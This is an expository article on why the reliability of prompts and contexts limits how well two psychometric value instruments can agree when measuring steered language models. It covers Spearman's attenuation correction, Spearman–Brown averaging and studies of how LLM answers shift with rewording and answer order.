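# How Prompt and Context Reliability Limits Agreement Between Value Instruments for Steered Models

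## Steered models, value instruments and what it means for them to agree

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue any text it receives. Developers steer a model when they try to make it answer as though it held certain values or had a certain personality. The steering target is the value profile, trait level or persona they aim for. To check whether the steering worked, researchers mostly use methods from psychology. They give the model a questionnaire or a set of scenarios and turn its responses into value or trait scores. An instrument is a questionnaire, scenario test or scoring procedure used in this way.

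A careful researcher measures a steered model's values with two instruments. If a model steered toward tradition scores high on tradition in both, and one steered toward novelty scores low in both, the steering has probably changed more than the answers on one instrument. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the instruments may measure different things, or they may measure the same thing so unreliably that rewording the prompt moves the scores about as far as the steering did. Noisy scores cannot be expected to correlate highly, even when both instruments measure the same thing. The highest correlation one can expect from two instruments with independent errors is called their reliability ceiling, and it depends only on how reliable each instrument is.

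### Three ways to steer

The easiest way for a developer to steer a model towards valuing tradition highly is with a prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Respond as if you prioritize cultural traditions". Longer prompts name and define a value, or describe a person who holds it.

The developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and intervene inside the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Han and colleagues collect answers to many user questions and have a second model sort them by whether they express a given value. They subtract the average activations of the answers that don't express it from the average activations of those that do, which gives an activation vector **v**. At one chosen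 layer, they then replace each activation **a** with **a** + α**v**, where the number α sets the strength of the steering.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. In preference training, one common form, the developer supplies pairs of replies to the same question and trains the model to favor one reply in each pair. In the running example, the favored reply would be the one that defers to custom. The tendency then persists without an instruction or an added vector.

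To study agreement, a researcher needs several models steered toward different values, such as tradition, security and self-direction, or toward one value at several strengths.

### What an item looks like and how it becomes a score

Two of the most common value instruments come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The theory defines tradition as respect for and commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. The older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, consists of 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).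 The terms for tradition include "devout", "humble", "moderate" and "respect for tradition".

The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaces the abstract terms with short descriptions of people, and respondents judge how similar each person is to them. It has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The social-science institute GESIS documents the 21-item version from the European Social Survey, which has two portraits for tradition. One describes a person who follows the customs of their religion or family, and the other describes a person who is humble and modest and avoids attention. The six possible answers range from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the score for a value is the mean of its items. If the steered model picks the top answer (6) for the first portrait and a middling one (3) for the second, its tradition score is only 4.5, even though it followed a prompt about cultural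 traditions exactly.

Some respondents rate nearly everything as important. GESIS therefore recommends centering scores for most comparisons by subtracting the respondent's mean over all items from each value score. A tradition score of 5.5 becomes 1.5 for a model whose overall mean is 4.0, but only 0.3 for one whose overall mean is 5.2. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) explains that behavior depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance.

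The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* is based on a different theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the version by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, and how far they agree with a set of statements. Each foundation has six items scored from 0 to 5, so its total ranges from 0 to 30. There is no scale for tradition. The closest is authority, but only one of its six items mentions tradition, the one about whether someone "conformed to the traditions of society". The others concern respect, disorder, sex roles and a soldier's duty to obey.

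Moral foundations vignettes describe concrete acts instead of principles. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used a set in which respondents picture an employee undermining her boss's ideas in front of others and rate how wrong this is from 1 to 5. A model could endorse deference in the abstract and still rate this employee's conduct as not wrong.

Personality inventories work much like the value questionnaires. The Big Five traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models two inventories of these traits, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. A typical item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with five possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They recorded the possible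 answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer.

Scenario and open-ended tests come closer to ordinary use. In the simplest kind, the model chooses between two defensible courses of action. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) scores such a test by the share of choices that fall on one pole of a value dimension. When the model writes freely, another language model usually judges the text. Han and colleagues use one judge to rate open answers to the portrait items from 0 to 10, and another to pick whether the steered or unsteered reply to a dilemma better expresses the value. The judge is part of the instrument, so replacing it can change a model's scores even when the model stays the same.

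### Reliability, validity and correlation

A score is reliable to the extent that measuring again would reproduce it. For steered models, reliability is the share of the variance in scores between steering targets that would reappear under a new replicate, where a replicate is one of several interchangeable ways of giving the instrument, or one of several runs. Reliability across wordings is 1 if a rewording leaves the differences between targets intact and 0 if it reshuffles them completely. The definition doesn't specify what counts as interchangeable, so a reliability figure means little unless one knows what varied. Cronbach's alpha, the figure psychologists report most often, rises when the items of one scale vary together, but a scale with a high alpha can still give different scores when the instructions surrounding all its items change.

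An instrument is valid if its score reflects the value it is named after. It can be reliable without being valid. For example, if some steering prompts merely make a model more likely to agree with any statement, a questionnaire may rank the targets the same way every time but measure their tendency to agree. Validity does require reliability, because a score that is mostly noise does not reflect anything well.

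Convergent validity means that two measures of the same value or trait correlate, so testing it requires a second instrument. Serapio-García and colleagues compute it by correlating each IPIP-NEO trait with the same trait on the Big Five Inventory. They also require those correlations to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average, since two inventories that correlate on everything have not separated the traits. These tests assume that both instruments measure the same values or traits. Didenko and colleagues point out that Schwartz's self-direction has no direct counterpart on the sacred–secular dimension of another well-known value theory. A low correlation between those two would therefore be unsurprising.

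A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that describes how far two lists of scores go up and down together. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 one list falls steadily as the other rises. For scores *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The numerator grows when the same targets lie above average in both lists. The denominator removes the units, so a six-point questionnaire can be compared with a ten-point judge rating. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so *r* would stay the same if one instrument scored every target two points higher. We also cannot tell from *r* whether steering raised the scores, which would require an unsteered baseline.

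### Two questions, two correlations

The invented scores below come from a portrait questionnaire (1 to 6) and a judged scenario test (0 to 10), each given in two wordings. The first five rows show the tradition scores of five steering targets. The last four show the tradition target's scores on the other values, so its profile is the first row plus the last four.

| Steering target | Value scored | Questionnaire, wording 1 | Questionnaire, wording 2 | Scenarios, wording 1 | Scenarios, wording 2 |
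|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Tradition | 5.5 | 5.0 | 8 | 7 |
| Security | Tradition | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Benevolence | Tradition | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-direction | Tradition | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Stimulation | Tradition | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Tradition | Security | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tradition | Benevolence | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Tradition | Self-direction | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
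| Tradition | Stimulation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

How closely the two instruments agree on the order of the steering targets for tradition depends on the wording. With wording 1 of each, the questionnaire scores in the first five rows lie 1.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.5 from their mean, and the scenario scores lie 3, 2, −1, 0 and −4 from theirs. The products add up to 11.5, the denominator is √(5 × 30), or about 12.2, and *r* is 0.94. With wording 2 of each, *r* is 0.17. A researcher who tried only the first pair would report excellent agreement, while one who tried only the second would conclude that the instruments measure different things. Neither would know that the questionnaire correlates only 0.70 with its own rewording, and the scenario test only 0.71. With just five targets, a correlation can also swing widely by chance.

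Agreement can also mean that the instruments order the values alike within one target. For the tradition target, both rank tradition, security and benevolence well above self-direction, with stimulation last. The correlation between the two instruments is 0.96 to 0.98 for every pairing of wordings.

So the same data can yield a near-perfect correlation across values and a poor one across targets. This pattern could also arise in real data. If a model rates benevolence above stimulation under almost any instruction, two instruments will agree on that ordering within every target, even where the steering did nothing. The opposite can happen too. If the scenario test added four points to every stimulation score, the targets would keep their order on stimulation, but the profile within each target would change. Schwartz also made both comparisons in people. In a sample of Israeli students, he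 correlated the survey and the portraits across students, one value at a time, and then correlated the two lists of ten group averages.

The correlation across targets is more direct evidence of whether steering worked, and "cross-instrument agreement" refers only to this correlation. The same distinction applies when one instrument is used in two contexts. Rank-order stability is how well the targets keep their order on one value when the context changes. Profile stability, also called ipsative stability, is how well the values keep their order within one target or model.

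### What varies between one measurement and the next

A configuration is one specific way of giving an instrument, and at least five things can differ between two measurements of the same steered model:

- The choice of items. The two tradition portraits in the European Social Survey concern custom and modesty. Schwartz had proposed two others, on religious practice and on being satisfied with what one has. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, present a newer version with a single tradition item, about following cultural, family or religious traditions, and a separate item for humility. The model that scored 4.5 above might well score 6 on this version.
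- The wording, both of the item and of the text around it. Serapio-García and colleagues deliberately vary the phrase that introduces an item and the way the prompt presents the answer scale. Translation into another language is a larger change of the same kind.
- The order of the answers. "Very much like me" can come first or last, and either option in a two-way choice can carry the label A. A model that favors one position whatever it contains has a response bias.
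- The preceding conversation, which may be an unrelated chat or simply the earlier items of the questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues present each item separately, so that one answer cannot influence the next. A researcher who puts forty items into one prompt gives up that protection.
- Random sampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

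Researchers often try to remove the last of these by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. The model then always picks its most probable next token. Even then, Didenko and colleagues note, commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs, partly because of how their hardware groups requests together. And even if a rerun does return identical answers, researchers can't tell from this how much the items, the wording, the answer order or the preceding conversation affects the score, because all four were the same in both runs.

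Setting the temperature to zero can even increase the effect of wording. Suppose a model chooses the traditional option in a scenario with probability 0.55, and a rewording lowers this to 0.45. With ordinary sampling over many runs, the share of traditional choices falls by ten percentage points, but at temperature zero it falls from 100 percent to zero. Didenko and colleagues cite a more general statistical warning that a lower temperature may only move variance from repeated answers to one question into the differences between questions, where rerunning the same prompt cannot average it out.

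## How unreliable scores limit the correlation between two instruments

If a researcher gave the tradition questionnaire to a steered model in every acceptable wording, answer order and context, psychologists would call the average of the results a true score. The idea goes back to Francis Edgeworth, who argued in 1888 that the mean judgment of competent critics of a student essay can count as the true judgment, and each critic's deviation from it as error. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) describes how classical test theory, the standard theory of test scores, turned this suggestion into a definition of a person's true score as the expected value of their score over repeated measurements.

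With people, the repeated testing in this definition has to be imagined, because anyone who answers the same question many times remembers, learns and tires. The theory's main textbook, by Lord and Novick (1968), therefore uses a thought experiment in which a Mr. Brown says whether he favors the United Nations, has the exchange washed from his brain, and answers again, many times. His true score is the share of favorable answers. A language model comes much closer to Mr. Brown than people do, because it starts each new conversation with no trace of the last one unless a developer has given it a memory. A researcher can therefore run the series and estimate the true score from it.

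### From true scores to a ceiling

A steering target's score on the first instrument is *X* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the true score and *E* is the error that comes with one particular configuration. Its score on the second instrument is *Y* = *U* + *F*, where *U* is the true score and *F* is the error. The variance of *X* is the average squared deviation of the targets' scores from their mean. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the average product of each target's deviations from the two means. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

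Since each score is a sum, the covariance splits into four parts:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*, *U*) + Cov(*T*, *F*) + Cov(*E*, *U*) + Cov(*E*, *F*)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts are zero on average, so noise doesn't change the covariance. It does increase the variances, because Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*E*). *Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains, for measurements of yeast cells, that the errors cancel in the numerator of the correlation but not in the denominator.

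The reliability of *X* is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, *R*(*X*) = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*), so Var(*X*) equals Var(*T*) / *R*(*X*). Putting this and the matching expression for *Y* into the denominator gives

*r*(*X*, *Y*) = *r*(*T*, *U*) × √(*R*(*X*) × *R*(*Y*))

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction based on this relation in 1904, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* still gives the relation in this form. The correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed √(*R*(*X*) × *R*(*Y*)), the reliability ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the ceiling is √0.30, or 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then be 82 percent of the ceiling, even though it looks mediocre on its own. Making the weaker instrument perfectly reliable would raise the ceiling only to 0.77, because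 the other instrument would still be noisy.

Researchers already apply this ceiling to language models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the example of two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, whose correlation cannot exceed 0.85. The paper compares the internal representations of small models, not their value scores.

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- For every target, the error averages to zero over replicates. This is true by definition, since the true score is that average, as long as the configurations in the study are a fair draw from the replicates the researcher has in mind.
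- The errors are unrelated to the true scores. This follows from the first assumption, because an error that averages to zero for every target cannot systematically favor the targets with high true scores.
- The errors of the two instruments are unrelated to each other. Nothing in the definitions guarantees this, and a researcher who gives both instruments in one conversation can easily violate it.
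- The correlation is Pearson's. For correlations between ranks, the formula is only an approximation.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, add that the formula can correct a correlation only if no replicate shifts all the units at once. Suppose one wording raises every target's tradition score by a point. The shift drops out of the correlation if all the targets receive that wording, but adds noise if only some do. A reliability estimate that ignores which wording produced which score also counts the shift as noise and comes out too low. It is therefore safest to give every target the same set of configurations and use an estimate that separates shared shifts from noise.

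The ceiling applies to the expected correlation, and a single sample can exceed it by chance. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* drew subsamples of people's data on pairs of tasks, 1,000 times at each of several levels of reliability. Low reliability lowered the mean correlation below the underlying one, and the correlations in individual subsamples varied around that mean.

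In the previous section's invented scores for tradition, each instrument correlated about 0.7 with its own rewording, so the ceiling is also about 0.7. The four pairings of wordings give correlations of 0.94, 0.59, 0.42 and 0.17. Their mean, 0.53, is below the ceiling, but 0.94 is well above it.

Correlations can exceed the ceiling in larger samples too. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, discusses a study of 488 sixth-graders in which two self-concept questionnaires correlated 0.57. Their reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the ceiling was just under 0.56 and the corrected correlation was 1.03, which is impossible for a true correlation. Moss's 95 percent confidence set for the true correlation runs from 0.84 to 1, so the two questionnaires may measure the same thing or merely similar things. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* is stricter and treats a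 corrected value above 1 as a sign that the data violate the model. Either chance or a violated model could produce such a value, and the number of targets helps to decide between them. With a dozen targets, chance is the likely explanation. With several hundred, a value far above the ceiling suggests that the instruments share some of their error or that a reliability estimate is too low. The correction fails when the reliabilities are close to zero.

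### Averaging over configurations

Adding more steering targets does not raise the limit that unreliable scores place on the correlation. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, warned that more observations do not remove the gap between the observed and the true correlation. With more targets, the observed correlation becomes a more precise estimate of a value that is too low. To raise the limit, the researcher has to give each instrument in several configurations and average each target's scores across them.

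Averaging over *K* replicates leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by *K*, provided the errors are independent. The reliability of the average then follows the Spearman–Brown formula, named after two papers of 1910, where *R*₁ is the reliability of a single configuration:

*R*ₖ = *K* × *R*₁ / (1 + (*K* − 1) × *R*₁)

With four configurations, this is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.80 for *R*₁ = 0.50 and 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86 for *R*₁ = 0.60.

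| Configurations averaged | Reliability of the first instrument | Reliability of the second instrument | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Three extra configurations per instrument raise the ceiling on the correlation by 0.28, while the next six add less than 0.10. If a single configuration has reliability of about one half, four to ten per instrument are reasonable for most purposes.

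The configurations must differ in whatever causes the error. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the error variance is also 1, of which 0.6 comes from the wording and 0.4 from random sampling of the answers. A researcher who asks 100 times in one wording removes nearly all of the sampling error but none of the wording error, so the reliability across wordings is only 0.62. Asking once in each of four wordings raises the reliability to 0.80 with 4 runs instead of 100.

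Li and Ni found that a single prompt can be a poor measure. They gave multiple-choice questions to 15 unsteered open models, crossing four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. When they used one configuration to measure how difficult each question was for a model, the reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, so at least 35 percent of the variance between questions was noise. Their units were test questions, so the figure does not apply to steering targets, but the Spearman–Brown formula does. They also point out that the reliability used in a correction must be for the same number of replicates as the scores. If a researcher correlates averages over four configurations, the correct ceiling in the example above is 0.83, and dividing by 0.55 would exaggerate the agreement.

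### The spread of the steering targets

Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from true differences between models, so it depends on how much the models differ as well as on the instrument. For example, two researchers might use the same questionnaire, which has an error variance of 1. The first researcher steers half the models strongly toward tradition and half strongly away from it, so their true scores lie two points above and two points below the mean. The true variance is 4, and the reliability is 4 / 5, or 0.80. The second researcher steers gently, so the true scores lie only half a point from the mean. The true variance is 0.25, and the reliability is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. If a second instrument has the same reliability as the questionnaire in each experiment, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.80 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

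Borsboom points out that reliability is meaningful only for differences between individuals in a specific population. For one person, or one steering target, reliability is zero by definition because there are no differences to reproduce.

Extreme steering can also raise the correlation between the true scores themselves. Suppose each instrument also measures something systematic of its own, such as attitudes to religion in one and to superiors at work in the other, which adds a variance of 1. With strong steering, the instruments share a variance of 4 out of a total of 4 + 1 + 1 and correlate 0.67. With gentle steering, the same instruments share 0.25 out of 2.25 and correlate 0.11.

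The 0.67 is still correct, and a developer who only needs to tell strongly traditional models from strongly untraditional ones can rely on it. A developer who wants to make a model slightly more traditional needs to know how the instruments perform on small differences, and an experiment with only a "high" and a "low" condition provides almost no evidence about that. Similarly, if unsteered models hardly differ in how they rate tradition, an instrument may have low reliability among them and still work well on models steered far apart. A reliability figure should therefore be reported with the spread of the true scores or, failing that, with the error variance, which is easier to carry over to another set of targets.

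### Errors that the two instruments share

If a researcher gives the questionnaire and the scenario test after the same unrelated chat, that chat may push a target's scores on both instruments in the same direction. Cov(*E*, *F*) is then no longer zero, and the formula gains a second term:

*r*(*X*, *Y*) = *r*(*T*, *U*) × √(*R*(*X*) × *R*(*Y*)) + *r*(*E*, *F*) × √((1 − *R*(*X*)) × (1 − *R*(*Y*)))

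The new term is the correlation between the errors, weighted by the share of the variance that is error. If the true correlation is 0.5, both instruments have a reliability of 0.6, and the errors correlate at 0.5, then the first term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The observed correlation is their sum, 0.50, which happens to equal the true correlation. A researcher who assumes independent errors would divide it by 0.6 and report 0.83, making two moderately correlated instruments appear almost interchangeable.

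Errors can also correlate negatively. If the errors of the two instruments above correlated at −0.5, the instruments would correlate at only 0.10. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error can inflate or deflate a correlation, and that Spearman's formula is the right correction only when the error is simple, additive and uncorrelated between the two measures.

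Higher reliability makes the naive correction more accurate. If both reliabilities were 0.9 and everything else stayed the same, the observed correlation would again be 0.50, but the naive correction would give 0.56.

How strongly errors correlate in practice varies a good deal. Li and Ni computed two scores of how hard an image is to classify from the same training run of an image classifier, and the errors correlated +0.28. In their simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimated correlation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports a much smaller effect. Agreement between two language models was 0.035 higher when they were compared on the same sample of sentences than on different samples. Neither study used value instruments, so a researcher who measures steered models would have to estimate the effect separately.

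Le, Schmidt and Putka (2007), in *The Multifaceted Nature of Measurement Artifacts*, worked through a solution for questionnaires given to people. They simulated 500 respondents with two attitudes whose true correlation was 0.50. Each respondent's mood on a given day affected the measures of both attitudes. Measures taken on the same day correlated 0.26 and 0.30, while those taken on different days correlated 0.24 and 0.25. Dividing the average different-day correlation by the ceiling gave 0.498, whereas the same-day correlations would have given about 0.58. The inflation was modest because mood accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in any score.

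Testing a steered model in a new conversation, with newly drawn wording, answer order and preceding chat, is the equivalent of testing a person on a different day. A researcher can give the questionnaire in one conversation and the scenario test in another, and draw these settings separately for each.

The effect of the steering prompt is harder to separate. If the researcher uses a single prompt to steer a model toward tradition, any peculiarity in its phrasing affects scores on both instruments, no matter how many conversations there are. For example, a prompt that mentions grandparents might make the model unusually deferential to old people. Whether this effect counts as shared error depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

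### Which reliability belongs in the formula

Li and Ni offer a rule for deciding what counts as noise. A condition is fixed if it is named in the reported result, and a replicate if it is not named and its possible settings are interchangeable. Researchers should apply the rule before they look at the data.

In Li and Ni's results on a set of science questions, the unsteered model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Researchers normally state the number of examples with such results, so it is a fixed condition, and each setting needs its own comparison. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat a condition as fixed, because separating two settings that actually agree only reduces statistical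 power somewhat.

Suppose a researcher claims that models prompted for different values rank in the same order on the European Social Survey portraits and on a scenario test, both in English. The two instruments and the language are fixed because they are part of the claim. The introductory wording and the order of the answers are left open, so they are replicates, and reliability must be measured by how consistent scores remain when the wording or answer order changes. An unrelated chat before the questionnaire is also a replicate if such chats are interchangeable. A chat in which the user attacks tradition is not interchangeable with one about cooking, and would need a separate claim.

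The same rule applies to the steering prompt. If the claim is about one exact prompt, the deference to old people is a real effect of that prompt and belongs to the true score. If the claim is about steering toward tradition in general, each phrasing of the prompt is a replicate. The researcher then needs several paraphrases of each steering prompt and should use different ones for the two instruments so that their errors do not correlate.

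Cronbach's alpha, which many researchers would use because it requires only one administration of the questionnaire, misses errors that affect all the items at once. It estimates how consistent the total score would be if similar items were used instead. If a certain introduction raises all the tradition answers of some targets and lowers all those of others, alpha counts the resulting variance as reliable. In studies of people, mood on the day of the test causes the same problem. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003) concluded in *Beyond alpha* that missing this kind of error leads researchers to overestimate reliability and correct too little. In *Estimation of Transient Error in Cognitive Ability Scales*, 123 people took eight speeded tests twice, a week apart, and a coefficient based on a single occasion overstated reliability by 2 to 26 percent.

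Alpha can also underestimate reliability. Even when the errors of the items are independent, it is in general only a lower bound, and Moss cites a simulation in which it was too low by as much as 20 percent when the items did not all measure the true score equally well. Alpha also does not fit the example above. The claim names the European Social Survey portraits, so the items are fixed and their choice is not a source of error. Alpha would count the choice of items as noise and ignore the wording and context, which vary.

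A better estimate comes from giving each instrument to all the targets in at least two independently drawn configurations, in separate conversations, and correlating the results across configurations. The configurations should differ in everything the claim does not specify.

Le and colleagues also count the choice of instrument as a source of error. They estimate reliability by correlating two different scales for the same attitude, given on different occasions. This makes sense for a researcher who, for example, wants to relate job satisfaction to pay and does not care which satisfaction scale was used. It cannot help with cross-instrument agreement, because the correction would divide the correlation between the two instruments by itself, which always gives 1.

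*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between psychological scales in people with those that a language model produces. It uses alpha to correct the human correlations for unreliability but leaves the model's uncorrected, because the model has no equivalent of subject-level reliability. A set of steering targets does have an equivalent, because the targets take the place of the subjects. Their scores are reliable if the differences between targets reappear in a new configuration.

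### The objection that a true score need not measure anything

In 1999 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that researchers should routinely correct correlations for measurement error when they test theories. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2002), in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs*, objected that a corrected correlation is between true scores, which are only averages over replicates, rather than between constructs, the attributes that the tests are supposed to measure.

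Borsboom uses a deliberately absurd test to show that a test can be reliable without measuring any attribute of interest. It has one item about wanting to be a military leader, one arithmetic problem and one item about being over six feet tall, and the total score is multiplied by the number of letters in the person's name. People would get much the same score each time, so the test is reliable and everyone has a true score on it. The equivalent for a steered model might be the number of times it picks option A.

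Even a valid test can have true scores that differ from the construct. Borsboom imagines a diagnostic test for Alzheimer's disease that is positive for 80 percent of patients who have the disease and 30 percent of those who don't. If having the disease counts as 1 and not having it as 0, the true scores are 0.80 and 0.30. This difference would not affect a correlation, because it only changes the units. A true score that also reflects something besides the construct is a more serious problem.

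Le and colleagues, including Schmidt, agree that true scores contain such variance. They propose measuring each construct with several different scales, so that variance specific to one scale counts as error. They cite a study of positive and negative mood in which the estimated correlation was −0.34 with one measure of each and −0.85 with several.

*Are True Scores and Construct Scores the Same?* adds a second reply, based on simulations in which the true scores had a differently shaped distribution from the construct. When the construct was normally distributed, the correlation between true scores and construct fell by only 0.02 on average. When neither was normal, it fell by 0.05. The paper concludes that scales built on a theory usually correlate highly with their constructs, but warns that even a small shortfall can mislead. If two measures of the same thing correlate 0.95 after correction,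 a researcher may wrongly conclude that they measure two closely related things.

These simulations assume that the scale measures its construct and test how much the shape of the distribution matters. It is not yet known whether a questionnaire written for people measures a value at all in language models, so the second reply is weaker here than in personnel research. The first reply helps only if the additional instruments do not have the same flaw.

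The ceiling does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it is derived only from averages over replicates. If reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 are correct and the errors are independent, the highest correlation one can expect is about 0.55, whatever the instruments measure. The objection concerns how to interpret a high corrected correlation. If the questionnaire and the scenario test correlate perfectly after correction, their true scores put the steering targets in the same order with the same relative distances. That could be because both measure how much each model values tradition, or because both measure how readily it agrees with whatever it reads.

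## Experiments that change only the wording or the order of answers

The ceiling formula requires measured reliabilities. The most direct way to measure one is to change only one feature of the configuration and see how far the scores move. Most researchers who have run such experiments used unsteered models and counted how many answers changed. These counts show which features need several replicates, but they are not reliabilities.

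### Reworded items and reversed scales

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 unsteered models three questionnaires: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They presented every item separately, ran each model five times and tested three changes one at a time: rephrasing the items, reversing the order of the answer options, and replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. They measured the share of answers that stayed the same.

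Rephrasing the items did little to reduce the models' consistency. Jung and colleagues also gave the original and rephrased items to 150 Americans, and most models were about as consistent as these people. The exceptions were all on the racism scale, mainly among small models such as Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The standard is lenient, though, because a model fails only if it would be an outlier among individual people.

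Reversing the order of the answer options doesn't change their meaning, so a careful respondent would give the same answer to nearly every item. Most models were far less consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism items and Llama 3.1 8B to 28 percent of the racism items, which is about what random choice would produce. Some answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, because the models sampled at their default temperatures. But most models kept at least 75 percent of their answers after the punctuation change, so sampling explains only a small part of the worst results.

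Jung and colleagues took their measure and the punctuation test from Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024). *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* put 693 questions from 39 instruments to 17 earlier models. Simple changes to the prompt caused problems for those models too, and most of them answered inconsistently when a statement was negated.

Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, ran a larger test on 1,235 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of public opinion survey questions. They gave each question five reworded answer scales, which could differ in phrasing, number of options or direction. They also put the options in six orders and labeled them in four ways. They tested eight open-weight models, both as base models, which have only learned to continue text, and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow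 requests. The base models sometimes gave opposite opinions on two versions of the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the responses by about half. If that variance is pure error and the true variance stays the same, a reliability of 0.50 would rise to 0.67. The tuned models are the relevant ones here because steering by prompt works only if the model follows instructions.

### Why a high share of unchanged answers can mislead

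In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used GPT-4o mini to generate 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, and had five unsteered models answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of a question's paraphrases that received the majority answer. The three most consistent models, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 90 to 91 percent.

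This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that tossed a coin between yes and no would reach 69 percent: the majority comes from the same five answers. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which compares the answers to the original question and its paraphrases and removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

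Kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the same three models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. A consistent model can have a low kappa if it gives the same answer to most questions. If a model answers yes to 92 percent of all questions, two unrelated sets of its answers would agree on about 85 percent of them by chance. If its answers to the original and the paraphrase agree on 90 percent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 0.33. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also agreed with each other on 92.9 percent of the prompts, which would fit with both giving one answer to almost everything.

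Scores can also change substantially while the ranking of models stays fairly stable. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased about 53,000 test questions five times each and gave them to 34 models. Accuracy fell, but the ranking changed little. The models' average accuracy on the original wording ranged from 24 to 87 percent. Even a noisy test can rank models well when they differ that much, but steering targets may lie much closer together.

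Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation between templates disappeared when another language model judged the answers, because the usual automatic scoring had rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A judge can also help with open-ended value tests, but not much with questionnaires that the model answers with only a number.

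### Why the order of the options matters

Order effects have two main explanations, and both probably hold. The first is that position matters when the model is nearly undecided. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a model judged each option alone, to rule out any effect of order, and then answered the full question with the options in their original order and in a shuffled one. Order mostly affected which of its few top-ranked options the model chose. If the same holds for value questionnaires, order should affect gently steered models more than strongly steered ones, because gentle steering leaves a model nearly undecided between two answers.

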